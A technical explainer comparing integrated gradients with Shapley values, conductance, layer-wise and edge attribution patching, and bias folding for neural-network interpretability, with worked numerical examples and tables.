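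Symmetric monotonicity applies when the output rises at least as steeply with one variable as with another everywhere between the baseline and the input. The first variable must then receive at least as much attribution per unit of its change from the baseline. The axiom also covers comparisons between variables in two different functions.

The rule for products of powers divides the credit in proportion to the exponents. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with a zero baseline, x₁ gets 100/101 of the output and x₂ gets 1/101. The continuity condition extends the rule to all analytic functions, which are smooth functions that equal their Taylor series near each point.

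Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, object that each such characterisation "fixes the attribution class and the path in advance". This objection is too strong for most of the results in the table, where the path follows from the axioms. But all of these results take the baseline as given, and each relies on at least one property that a reasonable person could reject. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves think there is probably no single best method.

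### The Shapley value

The best-known alternative to IG is the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. This method switches the variables one at a time from their baseline values to their actual values and measures how much the output changes at each switch. A variable's score is the average change in the output when that variable is switched, taken over all possible orders. Each order corresponds to a monotone path along the edges of the box between the baseline and the input, so the Shapley value belongs to Friedman's family. It also preserves symmetry, and it is excluded from the first row of the table only because that row is restricted to methods that use a single path.

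Shapley proved that his value is the only one that satisfies completeness, symmetry, dummy and linearity. These axioms resemble those for IG, but his theorem is about games in which each player is either in or out. When applied to a network, the Shapley value uses only the outputs at the corners of the box, where each variable is at either its baseline or its actual value. IG uses the slopes along the straight line through the box from the baseline to the actual values.

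Sundararajan and colleagues compare IG with the Shapley value on min(x₁, x₂), with x going from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Along the straight line x₁ is always the smaller variable, so IG gives it the full 1. The Shapley value gives each variable 0.5, because the output rises only when the second variable switches, and each variable is second in one of the two possible orders. They call the choice "somewhat subjective". In other cases IG's answer seems more natural. On x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ the Shapley value gives each variable half, and on (x₁ + x₂)³ at (1, 3) it gives 19 and 45, which are not proportional to the inputs.

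The practical differences are clearer. Sarpong and Commey put the limit for exact Shapley values at about 20 features, because the number of corners doubles with every new feature. Sampling some of the orders in which features are added reduces the computation, but a single order for an image of 100 × 100 pixels still takes 10,000 runs of the network. The corners also mix parts of the input and the baseline, so they can be very different from the network's training data.

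### Rotating the axes of a hidden layer

Apollo Research selects the straight line with an axiom designed for hidden layers. Its post adds consistency under coordinate transformations to implementation invariance, completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b). If the layer's perpendicular axes are rotated so that one points along the vector from the baseline to the activation, that axis must get all the credit. The other axes must get none, because the vector's coordinate on each of them is zero.

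For example, let the activations of two neurons be (3, 4) and the baseline (0, 0). On the new axes (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), the activations have coordinates (5, 0). The straight line from the baseline never moves along the second axis, so IG gives that axis zero attribution whatever the network does next. If neuron 1 changes first, however, the path passes through (3, 0), which has the new coordinates (1.8, −2.4). The second coordinate then goes from 0 to −2.4 and back, so that axis can receive nonzero attribution.

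Apollo's proof sketch uses a test function to show that this happens on every monotone path other than the straight line. Let u be the height along the activation vector, v the distance from the line through that vector, and z a positive constant. The function is

F = u × exp(−zv²)

On the line, F equals u, and away from the line it shrinks towards zero. The path starts at u = 0 and ends at u = L, the length of the vector, with v = 0 at both ends. The perpendicular axes affect F only through the exponential, so their total credit is ∫ u d(exp(−zv²)). Integration by parts turns this into L − ∫ exp(−zv²) du, and since L = ∫ du, the total is

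∫ (1 − exp(−zv²)) du

The expression in brackets is zero on the line and positive everywhere else. On a monotone path, neurons only move towards their final values, so u increases whenever the path moves. The integral is therefore positive for any monotone path that leaves the line. In the example with z = 1, the path through (3, 0) attributes about 3.2 of the output's 5 to the perpendicular axis. Averaging several monotone paths doesn't remove this attribution, because none of them can contribute a negative total to cancel the others.

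The sketch assumes that no monotone path produces a negative score, but with three or more neurons a single perpendicular axis can score below zero. The total over all the perpendicular axes can't be negative, which is enough for the proof. The sketch also uses Friedman's theorem for networks, so it needs non-decreasing positivity as an additional axiom.

The argument works only if the path stays the same when the axes rotate. If a method picks a new monotone path for each set of axes, the axiom excludes nothing. In the rotated axes, the perpendicular coordinates start and end at zero, so a monotone path in those axes must keep them at zero throughout. The Shapley value would satisfy the axiom if it were recomputed in the rotated axes.

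Apollo defends the axiom by arguing that hidden layers "don't come with an obvious privileged basis". A pixel is a natural unit, but any set of axes can describe a hidden layer, and structure that matters to the computation shouldn't depend on that choice. A path that switches neurons one at a time can also leave the subspace that the activations normally occupy, whereas a straight line between two points in a subspace stays inside it. The argument about the basis is weaker right after a ReLU, which acts on each neuron separately and so gives the neuron axes a special role.

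The axiom also implies that, for any single input, the direction of the activation vector gets all the credit. In the comments on the post, Apollo's side notes that every activation vector would then become its own feature, which is "clearly nonsense". To find useful axes, researchers have to look at which directions a network reuses across many inputs.

### Do the scores need to add up?

One commenter on Apollo's post rejected completeness. The commenter doubted that any sensible method could provide it, and saw no reason to care about the slope at the baseline, whether the baseline is zero or an average activation. Apollo replied that attributions need some normalisation, and that unbounded scores hardly count as attributions. Apollo called this view tentative, which is why the post's title calls IG only "a decent attribution method".

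The function F = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) has two redundant features. It rises with their sum until it reaches 1, then stays flat. At (1, 1), removing either feature leaves the output at 1, while removing both lowers it to 0. IG gives each feature 0.5, all of it from the half of the line nearer the baseline. In the commenter's view, the slopes there describe a situation the network isn't in. But measuring the effect of removing one feature at a time gives both features zero, even though the output depends on them.

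The effect of removing a feature is also measured in units of the output, so it has a scale but not a fixed total, and Apollo's point about normalisation is only partly right. Sundararajan and colleagues think the total matters when people use the output as a number, as when a model sets insurance premiums. It matters less for Apollo's purpose of telling strong connections between features from weak ones. Completeness also has a drawback, since an impossibility theorem shows that complete and linear scores are limited in what they can reveal about a network's behaviour.

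Apollo itself gives up completeness when it combines scores from many inputs. Positive and negative scores could cancel in an ordinary average, so Apollo takes the square root of the average squared score. The results no longer add up to the activation, but Apollo considers them workable in practice.

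## Applying the method to hidden layers

For an input variable, the straight line can only run through the space of inputs. A hidden neuron's activation depends on the input, so the line can run through either the space of inputs or the hidden layer's own activations. Researchers have done both, and some have mixed the two, so "the integrated gradients of a neuron" can mean at least three different quantities.

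To apply integrated gradients to a hidden layer, we split the network at that layer. Let h be the layer's activations at the actual input and h′ its activations at the baseline. Let G be the part of the network after the layer, which turns the layer's activations into the output.

### Three formulas

Layer IG treats the hidden layer as if it were the input to G. It draws a straight line from h′ to h and applies the usual formula, so neuron j scores

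(hⱼ − h′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂G/∂hⱼ (h′ + a(h − h′)) da

Apollo's post describes this version. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) use it in *Sparse Feature Circuits* to score the features of sparse autoencoders in a language model. They usually take h′ from a paired input, such as "The teachers" for "The teacher", and set h′ to zero when they have no pair.

Conductance, which Dhamdhere and colleagues introduced, keeps the straight line in the input. By the chain rule, the output's slope for input i is a sum with one term for each neuron in the layer, and each term is the slope of the output for that neuron times the slope of that neuron for input i. Conductance keeps only neuron j's term and adds it up over the inputs:

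Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂hⱼ × ∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ da

Both slopes are measured at the point x′ + a(x − x′). Before the sum over i, each pair of input and neuron has its own number. Adding these numbers over the neurons gives an input's ordinary IG score, and adding them over the inputs gives a neuron's total conductance. Dhamdhere and colleagues turned the separate numbers into pixel maps, which showed that one filter in an image classifier responded to glare and another to red regions. Lundstrom and colleagues use a similar idea in the other direction, to find the neurons responsible for a chosen region of an attribution map.

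Conductance was hard to compute in this form. Dhamdhere and colleagues had to add several gradient operators to their software, and they limited one experiment to 100 images because the calculation scaled badly. Shrikumar and colleagues found a shortcut. Moving the sum inside the integral gives Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ, which by the chain rule is just the rate at which neuron j's activation changes as a increases. If h(a) is the layer's activations at point a on the input line, total conductance becomes

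∫₀¹ ∂G/∂hⱼ (h(a)) × dhⱼ/da da

Neuron integrated gradients, as Shrikumar and colleagues call it, applies the general path formula to the hidden layer. The path h(a) is usually curved, even though the input moves in a straight line, because the earlier layers are nonlinear. Software approximates the integral for neuron j by multiplying the slope at each step by the change in the neuron's activation since the previous step, then adding the products. The method is equivalent to conductance and generally gives different results from layer IG.

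Work on circuits often uses a mixture of the two, which can be called the average-gradient form:

(hⱼ − h′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂G/∂hⱼ (h(a)) da

The total change in the activation is the same as in layer IG, but the slopes come from the input line, as in conductance. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) use this formula as a comparison method in *Matryoshka Attribution* and call it simply "Integrated Gradients".

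An older score called internal influence leaves out the factor in front and uses only the average slope, so it can have the wrong sign. Dhamdhere and colleagues give the example of a network that computes y = −x and then outputs y. When x goes from 0 to 1, the output falls from 0 to −1. The slope of the output with respect to y is 1, so y gets an influence of +1, but its conductance is −1.

### One example, three answers

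Suppose a layer has two neurons, h₁ = x and h₂ = x², and the output is their product, F = h₁h₂. As x goes from 0 to 1, both activations and the output also go from 0 to 1. The partial derivative of F is h₂ with respect to h₁ and h₁ with respect to h₂.

For layer IG, both activations equal a along the line. Each slope therefore averages 1/2, and each neuron scores 1/2.

At point a, the activations of h₁ and h₂ are a and a². The output's slope with respect to h₁ is a², and h₁ changes at a constant rate of 1, so its conductance is ∫ a² da = 1/3. The slope with respect to h₂ is a, and h₂ changes at a rate of 2a, so its conductance is ∫ 2a² da = 2/3.

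The average-gradient form uses the same slopes, a² and a, which average 1/3 and 1/2. Each activation changes by 1 in total, so its score equals its average slope.

| Method | h₁ | h₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer IG | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Conductance | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Average-gradient form | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 |

The average-gradient form isn't complete, because it ignores when an activation changes. Most of the increase in h₂ happens late on the path, when the slope for h₂ is also largest. Conductance multiplies the slope by the activation's rate of change at each point and then averages the products, while the average-gradient form multiplies the average slope by the average rate of change. The missing 1/6 is the covariance between the slope and the rate of change. In other networks this covariance can be negative, which makes the average-gradient total too high.

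Fixing this would take little extra computation. The passes that measure the slopes also produce the activations at every step, so software could save those activations and calculate conductance instead. The average-gradient form is simpler to program but seems to have no other advantage over conductance.

All three methods agree in two situations. If the activations change at a constant rate along the input line, the path through the hidden layer is straight and the covariance is zero. If the rest of the network is linear, the slopes are constant and every method gives slope times change. The choice of formula therefore matters most in the middle of a deep network, where there are nonlinear layers on both sides.

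The methods can also differ on whether a neuron gets any credit. If the second neuron is instead h₂ = x(1 − x), which rises from 0 and falls back to 0, the output is 0 at both ends. Layer IG gives both neurons zero, and conductance gives them 1/6 and −1/6. The average-gradient form gives them 1/6 and 0, although the output hasn't changed. Conductance makes sense here as an account of how the inputs' credit flows through the layer. But −1/6 is hard to justify as a measure of what h₂'s activation contributes at this input, because h₂ is 0 at both the baseline and the input.

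A different weakness of layer IG is that it can use activations the network never produces. In the original example, both activations are 0.5 halfway along its line, which is impossible in the network because h₂ is always the square of h₁. Conductance and the average-gradient form only use activations that the network computes for some point on the input line. In language models, though, those points are artificial too. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) note in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* that two sentences can't be blended as text, so the line has to run between their embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for the words.

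Formulas for layer IG can also obscure whether the neurons move together or one at a time. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that moves one neuron from its baseline value to its actual value while the others stay fixed. Taken literally, this isn't layer IG. In the original example, h₁ would move from 0 to 1 while h₂ stayed at 1, so the slope would always be 1 and h₁ would score 1. h₂ would also score 1, for a total of 2. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral for a single neuron is exactly the effect of patching that neuron, which one extra forward pass could measure directly. Marks and colleagues point out that nodes that don't depend on each other can be processed in parallel. If they all move together in the same pass, the result is layer IG.

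### Completeness holds for one layer at a time

Layer IG or conductance scores, summed over one full layer, equal the change in the output. Adding scores from several layers counts the same credit more than once. For example, let y = 2x, z = 3y and F = z. When x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises by 6. All of the credit passes through y and then z, so each gets a score of 6 and the total is 12.

Ranking components from different layers in one list has a similar problem. For each image, Dhamdhere and colleagues picked the ten filters with the highest conductance across several layers of the classifier. If an early filter feeds a later one, both can appear on the list because the same credit is counted for each.

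Most language models are transformers, in which attention blocks and multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks each add their output to a running total called the residual stream. Part of the signal therefore bypasses each block, so the neurons of one MLP don't form a full layer and can't account for the whole output. For example, if a block receives x, computes 2x and adds it to the stream, the stream then carries 3x. When x goes from 0 to 1, the stream increases by 3 units. The block's neurons account for 2 of these, and the other unit bypasses them.

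Bushnaq and colleagues deal with this by joining the residual stream and the activations of the parallel block into one long vector. Everything that goes from the input to the output must then pass through that vector, so the scores can add up.

With sparse autoencoders, the error term also needs a score. In Marks and colleagues' autoencoders, it accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance. They treat it as an extra component of the network so that the results include its effects.

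### From one layer to the next

To find out how parts of a network work together, researchers need scores for connections. Apollo's layer-to-layer attribution uses layer IG, but replaces the network's final output with a single feature in the next layer. If gᵢ is the function that computes feature i from the activations h, and the baseline is zero, the attribution from feature j to feature i is

Aᵢⱼ = hⱼ × ∫₀¹ ∂gᵢ/∂hⱼ (ah) da

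Let h = (2, 1), and let the next layer compute g₁ = ReLU(2h₁ − h₂) and g₂ = h₁h₂. Then g₁ = 3, and its slopes are 2 and −1 along the whole line from zero to h. Multiplying these by h₁ and h₂ gives attributions of 4 and −1. For g₂ = 2, the slopes average 1/2 and 1, so the attributions are 1 and 1. Each pair adds up to the value of its feature because both functions return zero at zero input. Folding biases into the weights is meant to ensure that attributions add up in this way.

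These attributions are local. They divide up the value of feature i even if nothing later in the network uses that feature. Bushnaq and colleagues partly compensate by scaling each feature according to its importance for the following layers before calculating the connections.

### Edge attribution patching

Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead estimates how much each connection matters for the final output, using a clean input, such as "The keys on the cabinet", and a corrupted one, such as "The key on the cabinet". A connection matters more if the loss, which measures how badly the model does on the task, would rise more when that connection carried its value from the corrupted input. Patching every connection separately takes a long time, since even GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, has 32,491 connections between its attention heads, MLPs, input and output.

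In a transformer, the input to a component v is the sum of the outputs of earlier components. Replacing the output of component u with its corrupted value on the way into v therefore changes v's input by z′ᵤ − zᵤ, where z′ᵤ is u's corrupted output and zᵤ its clean one. EAP multiplies this change by the slope of the loss L for v's input:

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) × ∂L/∂zᵥ

Here zᵥ is the input to v. The outputs are vectors, so the product is a dot product. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every connection.

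EAP measures the slope only at the clean input, so it has the usual problem with saturation. It also fails completely for one popular loss, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the patched and normal output probabilities. This divergence is at its minimum of zero when nothing is patched, so all its slopes there are zero.

Hanna and colleagues fix both problems with EAP-IG, which applies the average-gradient form to connections. It averages the slope over m points on the line between the corrupted and clean embeddings. The scores of all connections into v add up to the total change in v's input times the average slope, so they have the same gap in completeness as before.

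Marks and colleagues' version averages the slopes as the earlier components' activations move in a straight line from their corrupted to their clean values. This is closer to layer IG. To see how the variants differ, suppose u₁ = x and u₂ = x² are in the same layer, v receives their sum, and the output is F = (u₁ + u₂)². The clean input is x = 1, the corrupted input is x = 0, and the loss is −F. Corrupting both connections raises the loss by 4.

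| Method | Score of each connection | Total |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 4 | 8 |
| EAP-IG, line in the input | 5/3 | 10/3 |
| Activation version, both moving together | 2 | 4 |
| Patching one connection at a time | 3 | 6 |

None of the gradient methods matches the effect of patching a single connection here. The activation version gets the total right, but its score of 2 is lower than the actual effect of 3. EAP-IG's score is even lower. This may not matter for ranking connections, because a method can get their sizes wrong and still put them in a useful order.

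The activation version takes more passes. If it interpolates the activations of an early layer and a later one in the same pass, the later layer's activations no longer come from the computation the method is supposed to follow. Marks and colleagues therefore repeat their ten steps for each set of components that can be processed in parallel, so the amount of computation grows with the network's depth. Hanna and colleagues' version covers the whole network in m passes and performed about as well on their tasks.

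Integrated gradients (IG) also needs surprisingly few steps when applied to hidden layers. Hanna and colleagues used m = 5 and found that 3 would probably have been enough, whereas ordinary IG tends to need at least 20. They suggest two explanations. Choosing a circuit may not require accurate scores, and the activations on a clean and a corrupted sentence are probably much closer together than a photograph and a black image.

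They also tried averaging just two slopes, one at the clean input and one at the corrupted input, and found this method hard to beat. It might work well because the straight line in the input and the straight line in a full hidden layer begin and end at the same activations. Averaging the slopes at the two ends is therefore a one-step trapezoidal rule for layer IG, and it covers every layer at once. In the example above, it gives each connection (0 + 4)/2 = 2, the same as the activation version.

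### Is it cheaper than ablation?

In the comments on Apollo Research's post, a reader asked whether IG is strictly slower than ablation. Apollo agreed that it is slower for a single connection, because ablation takes one forward pass, while IG takes a forward and a backward pass for each of its m integration steps. But Apollo argued that IG is faster for computing all the connections between two layers. With d features in each layer, ablation would need d² forward passes, while IG would need only about d backward passes, or d × m counting the integration steps.

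Whether this is right depends on what the ablation measures:

| Quantity, for one input | Ablation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of all d features in a layer on the final output | d forward passes | m forward and m backward passes |
| Effect of all d features on all d features in the next layer | d forward passes through one layer | d × m backward passes through one layer |
| Effect of all d² separate connections on the final output | d² forward passes | Not measured by layer-to-layer attribution |

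To ablate a single connection, Bushnaq and colleagues set feature j to zero when computing feature i, keep its normal value when computing the other features, and run the rest of the network on the combined result. Every connection needs its own run. In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 768 dimensions, so with 768 features in each layer, measuring the effect of every ablation on the loss would take 768², or 589,824, runs per input.

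But layer-to-layer attribution stops at the next layer, so the middle row is the fair comparison. Setting feature j to zero and running one layer shows the change in all d features of the next layer at once. Doing this for every j takes 768 short forward passes. IG needs a backward pass for each target feature at each step, or 7,680 passes with ten steps. Bushnaq and colleagues can skip the integration for ReLU layers, where one gradient per target gives the exact answer, and they use the same shortcut as an approximation for similar activation functions. Even then, IG needs as many passes as zeroing each feature, so its advantage for this quantity is completeness.

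Integrated gradients is faster than ablation when the target is the final output, because one backward pass gives the slopes for all components, while ablation needs a separate forward pass for each. EAP-IG brings this speed to connections. It scores all 32,491 of them in GPT-2 small with five forward and backward passes, plus the passes that record the clean and corrupted activations. However, its scores only approximate the effects that patching would measure.

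### Averaging over many inputs

A connection between two features may be strong on some inputs and absent on others. Apollo's square root of the average squared score, known as the root mean square, gives one number per connection:

Eᵢⱼ = √(average of Aᵢⱼ(x)² over all inputs x)

Using the root mean square of a feature's contributions, instead of their average, prevents positive and negative contributions from cancelling. Suppose a target feature equals 1 on two inputs. Feature A contributes 3 on one and −3 on the other, and feature B contributes −2 and 4. The averages are 0 and 1, which add up to the target's average of 1 but make A appear to have no effect. The root mean squares are 3 and about 3.2, which correctly show that both connections are strong, but they add up to about 6.2 instead of the target's average.

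The root mean square also discards the sign, so it doesn't distinguish a feature that raises the target from one that lowers it. Nor does it distinguish a weak, constant connection from a strong, rare one. A contribution of 0.1 on each of 100 inputs and a contribution of 1 on one input and nothing on the other 99 both give 0.1. Apollo accepts that averaging loses information about what an interaction does, but argues that its strength is still captured if the threshold for keeping a connection is low enough. This is reasonable for finding groups of strongly connected features, which was Apollo's purpose. But keeping a connection that matters on one input in a million would need a very low threshold, which would also let through many unimportant connections.

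In a transformer, contributions from different word positions can still cancel. A feature at one position can depend on features at several earlier positions, and Bushnaq and colleagues add up feature j's contributions from all these source positions before squaring. They then average the squares over target positions and inputs. If feature j contributes 3 from one word and −3 from another, the squared sum is zero.

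Squaring makes the calculation faster. The exact method needs separate gradients for every target word position. Bushnaq and colleagues instead give each target position a random sign and take the gradient of the sum of the signed values. If the attributions at two positions are 3 and 4, the squared result is 49 when the signs match and 1 when they differ. The average is 25, which equals 3² + 4². One random set of signs per input was usually accurate enough, and they found that extra computation was better used on more inputs than on more sets of signs.

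Marks and colleagues keep the signs of the effects and average them over examples. When the sentences share a template, they average each word position separately. Otherwise, they first add up a feature's effects over all positions. Cancellation is less of a problem for them because their scores measure effects on a specific contrast in the output, such as "is" against "are". A feature that helps and hurts the same answer equally often has no consistent effect on the task.

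Another commenter on Apollo's post suggested that studying individual inputs might be more useful than averaging, because some behaviour is specific to particular cases. A single input gives informative scores for fixed components, such as neurons. It is a problem when researchers also want to discover which directions in a layer matter, because layer IG with a zero baseline assigns all the credit to the direction of that input's activation vector, as in the earlier example with rotated axes. With two inputs whose activation vectors are (3, 4) and (4, 3), no single axis can lie along both, so the scores begin to depend on how the network uses the directions.

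## Folding biases into the weights

A layer computes act(Wx + b), and folding moves the biases b into the weight matrix W. Bushnaq and colleagues add a constant coordinate, which always equals 1, to the front of each layer's activation vector. The weight matrix gets an extra column, which holds the biases, and an extra row, which passes the 1 on to the next layer. Its block rows are (1, 0) and (b, W).

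For the earlier layer with the neurons ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 3) and ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂ + 4), the folded weights and the results at (3, 1) are:

| | Constant = 1 | x₁ = 3 | x₂ = 1 | Result after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Neuron 1 | −3 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Neuron 2 | 4 | 1 | −2 | 5 |

Neuron 1's value is the sum of the weights in its row, each multiplied by the activation at the top of its column: −3 × 1 + 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 2. The neurons have the same values as before, so the network still computes the same function.

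Bushnaq and colleagues call this mathematically convenient because it "makes attribution easier as zero input results in zero output". Zero input here includes the constant coordinate. If x₁ and x₂ are 0 but the constant is still 1, neuron 2 outputs its default of 4. If the constant is also 0, the whole layer outputs 0. Folding adds a dimension to the layer's input space, and no real input can produce the zero baseline in that space because the constant is always 1.

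### Which total the scores add up to

In the instructions for *rib (LIB)*, the software that accompanies the paper, the developers write that folding is "required for our integrated gradient formalism". But IG works on networks with biases, so it isn't obvious why folding is required.

Biases are folded into the weights because of a difference between two versions of completeness. In the standard version, the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the change in the output from the baseline. In Apollo Research's post, they add up to the value of the activation. The two versions agree only if F(x′) = 0. With a zero baseline, this holds only when the layer outputs zero for zero input.

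The neuron ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ + 1) outputs 4 at (1, 1). Without folding, the weighted sum plus bias rises from 1 to 4 along the line from the baseline (0, 0). The neuron is active along the whole line, so the slopes stay at 2 and 1, which are also the scores. These add up to 3, and the remaining 1 is the output at the baseline. With folding, the neuron becomes ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ + c), where c is the constant coordinate. All three variables go from 0 to 1, and their scores are 2, 1 and 1.

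If the bias is −1 instead, the output is 2 at (1, 1) and 0 at (0, 0), where ReLU cuts off the negative value. Without folding, the neuron is off for the first third of the line and on for the rest, so the average slopes are 4/3 and 2/3. These scores already add up to the output change of 2. With folding, the neuron computes ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − c), which is on as soon as the path leaves zero, and the scores for x₁, x₂ and c are 2, 1 and −1.

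| Neuron at (1, 1) | Method | x₁ | x₂ | Constant | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ + 1) | Unfolded | 2 | 1 | – | 3 | 4 |
| | Folded | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1) | Unfolded | 4/3 | 2/3 | – | 2 | 2 |
| | Folded | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |

So IG's own axioms don't require folding. The unfolded scores satisfy standard completeness in both examples, and in the one with the negative bias they also satisfy Apollo's stricter version. Folding is necessary only if the scores must account for the whole activation of every neuron, including neurons with positive biases.

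Folding can also change the scores of the inputs when no amount is missing, as it did for x₁ and x₂ with the negative bias. Without folding, each input's score for a ReLU neuron with a negative bias is its weight times its value, multiplied by the fraction of the line on which the neuron is on. That fraction depends on all the inputs. If x₂ rises from 1 to 4, the neuron is on for 5/6 of the line, and the score of x₁ rises from 1.33 to 1.67 although x₁ hasn't changed. With folding, the score of x₁ stays at 2.

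This is a decent argument for folding when the goal is to map connections, because a connection's score then equals its weight times the incoming activation whenever the receiving neuron is on. It assumes that the constant's baseline is 0, which is a separate choice.

### Sums that match between layers

Suppose the neuron with the positive bias, which outputs 4, feeds a feature y = 5h in the next layer, where h is the neuron's activation. Then y = 20. To trace these 20 units back to the inputs, we need to divide h's 4 units among the inputs. The scores computed without folding add up to only 3, so 5 of y's 20 units are not attributed to any input. In a network with dozens of layers, such gaps can accumulate.

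The folded scores divide h into 2, 1 and 1, so the 20 units split into 10 for x₁, 5 for x₂ and 5 for the constant. Every layer has its own constant, and the extra row of weights connects it only to the constant in the layer before. Credit that reaches a constant therefore passes only to earlier constants, back to the first layer.

Another way to make the sums match, without moving the biases, is to run the network on a baseline input and use the activations from that run as each layer's baseline. In the example, zero input gives h′ = 1 and y′ = 5. The scores of x₁ and x₂ add up to h − h′ = 3, and h's score for y is y − y′ = 15, so each layer's scores account for the full change in the next layer. But these scores explain how the activations differ from those in the baseline run, and Apollo wanted to explain the activations themselves.

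Using each layer's average activation as its baseline doesn't work as well. According to Apollo's post, a layer's average output generally differs from its output at the average input. For example, if x is −1 half the time and 1 the other half, its average is 0 and ReLU(0) = 0, but the average of ReLU(x) is 0.5. When x = 1, x gets an attribution of 1, although ReLU(x) is only 0.5 above its average.

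### Mean-centring with a matrix

Bushnaq and colleagues had a second reason for folding biases, which comes from the rest of their method. The Local Interaction Basis describes each layer with new feature directions. The first step in finding these directions is principal component analysis, which subtracts each activation's average over the dataset and then finds the directions in which activations vary most.

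Subtracting a nonzero average is not a linear operation, because it doesn't map zero to zero. It becomes linear if the activations are given an extra coordinate that always equals 1. For example, if two activations are 3 and 4 and their averages are 2 and 5, the centred values are 1 and −1. The matrix with rows (1, 0, 0), (−2, 1, 0) and (−5, 0, 1) turns (1, 3, 4) into (1, 1, −1). The negated averages are in the column that multiplies the constant, which is also where biases go when they are folded into the weights.

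The change of directions is then one matrix per layer, which combines the centring, two rotations and two rescalings. Because a linear map sends zero to zero and straight lines to straight lines, centring does not change the path from zero or the total credit for any target.

Centring does change how that total is divided. Suppose the target is g = 2f₁, where f₁ = 3 and its average is 2. Before centring, f₁ gets all 6 units. Afterwards, g is twice the centred value plus 4 times the constant, so the centred feature gets 2 and the constant gets 4. The constant's score in the new directions therefore includes the effect of the averages as well as the biases. This doesn't violate Apollo's axiom about rotated axes, because centring is not a rotation.

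Bushnaq and colleagues also leave the constant out of both decompositions. Otherwise, a step that drops directions with almost no variance would remove it, because it never varies, and the following rotation could mix it with real features. The centring formula must also exclude the constant. As printed, the formula applies to every coordinate, so it would subtract the constant's average of 1 and turn the constant into 0.

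### Why one gradient can replace the integral

A function is homogeneous of degree k if multiplying all its inputs by a positive number a multiplies its output by aᵏ. A folded ReLU layer is homogeneous of degree 1 because doubling its input activations, including the constant, doubles every weighted sum and therefore every ReLU output. The unfolded neuron ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ + 1) is not homogeneous, since doubling the inputs (1, 1) raises its output from 4 to 7, not 8.

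*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* contains the proof that homogeneity makes the integral unnecessary for a zero baseline. Start with F(ax) = aᵏF(x) and take the slope of both sides with respect to xᵢ. After dividing by a, this gives

∂F/∂xᵢ (ax) = aᵏ⁻¹ × ∂F/∂xᵢ (x)

The slope anywhere on the line is thus the slope at the end, multiplied by a known power of a. The integral of aᵏ⁻¹ from 0 to 1 is 1/k, so

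IGᵢ(x) = (1/k) × xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ (x)

For k = 1, IG is the same as gradient times input. For the product x₁x₂, which has degree 2, the formula gives half of gradient times input. At (2, 3), gradient times input is 6 for each variable, so the formula gives each a score of 3, the same as the full integral.

The shortcut is usually badly wrong if the biases stay outside the weights. In the same paper, the average relative difference between gradient times input and IG on three ordinary image classifiers is 79% for AlexNet, 94% for ResNet-50 and 98% for VGG16. When these networks are trained without biases, the difference is at most 1.2%.

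The result also holds for a whole ReLU network, as long as each layer passes its constant on to the next. The network is then homogeneous of degree 1 in its inputs and the first constant together. Srinivas and Fleuret state the resulting equation in terms of the individual biases:

F(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ + Σₖ bₖ × ∂F/∂bₖ

Here each bias bₖ gets its own score, while folding adds these scores into a single score for the constant. In the two-neuron example at (3, 1), the biases' scores are −3 and 4, which add up to the 1 unit missing from the inputs' scores. Because of the chain rule, dividing credit one layer at a time, as with the 20 units above, gives the same shares as taking one gradient through the whole network.

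Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) derived the same equation in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, while studying why image classifiers that resist small malicious changes to a picture tend to have gradient maps that resemble the picture. If a two-class ReLU network has no biases, its score is exactly the sum of each pixel times its gradient. The size of that score divided by the length of the gradient estimates how far the picture is from being classified differently, and also measures how well the gradient lines up with the picture. Biases add a second term to the score, which weakens the connection between this distance and the alignment.

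### What the shortcut gives up

Homogeneity keeps the gradient constant along the path. As the activations and the constant shrink together, every weighted sum keeps its sign, so no ReLU switches on or off before the path reaches zero. Averaging the gradient along the path therefore gives the same result as computing it once at the original activations.

But folding can hide a switch that an explanation needs to show. The neuron ReLU(1 − 3x) outputs 1 at x = 0 and 0 at x = 1. Unfolded IG gives x a score of −1, correctly showing that x turned the neuron off. Folded IG uses ReLU(c − 3x), which is 0 along the entire path, so x and the constant c both score 0. In a map of connections built from folded scores, an input that completely suppresses a neuron looks the same as one that has no effect on it.

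Saturation becomes a problem again for the same reason. In the earlier example of 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, folding both biases moves all of x's credit to the constant. When all of a ReLU network's biases are folded, its IG scores for the inputs equal gradient times input, so the integral no longer corrects for saturation.

### Activation functions other than ReLU

The argument so far depends on ReLU returning 0 at 0 and being homogeneous. ReLU also keeps the constant unchanged, because ReLU(1) = 1. Squared ReLU has the same properties, but it is homogeneous of degree 2, so IG is half of gradient times input. The other activation functions in the table each lack at least one of these properties.

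| Function | Value at 0 | Value at 1 | Degree of homogeneity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared ReLU | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| GELU | 0 | 0.84 | None |
| SiLU | 0 | 0.73 | None |
| Tanh | 0 | 0.76 | None |
| Sigmoid | 0.5 | 0.73 | None |

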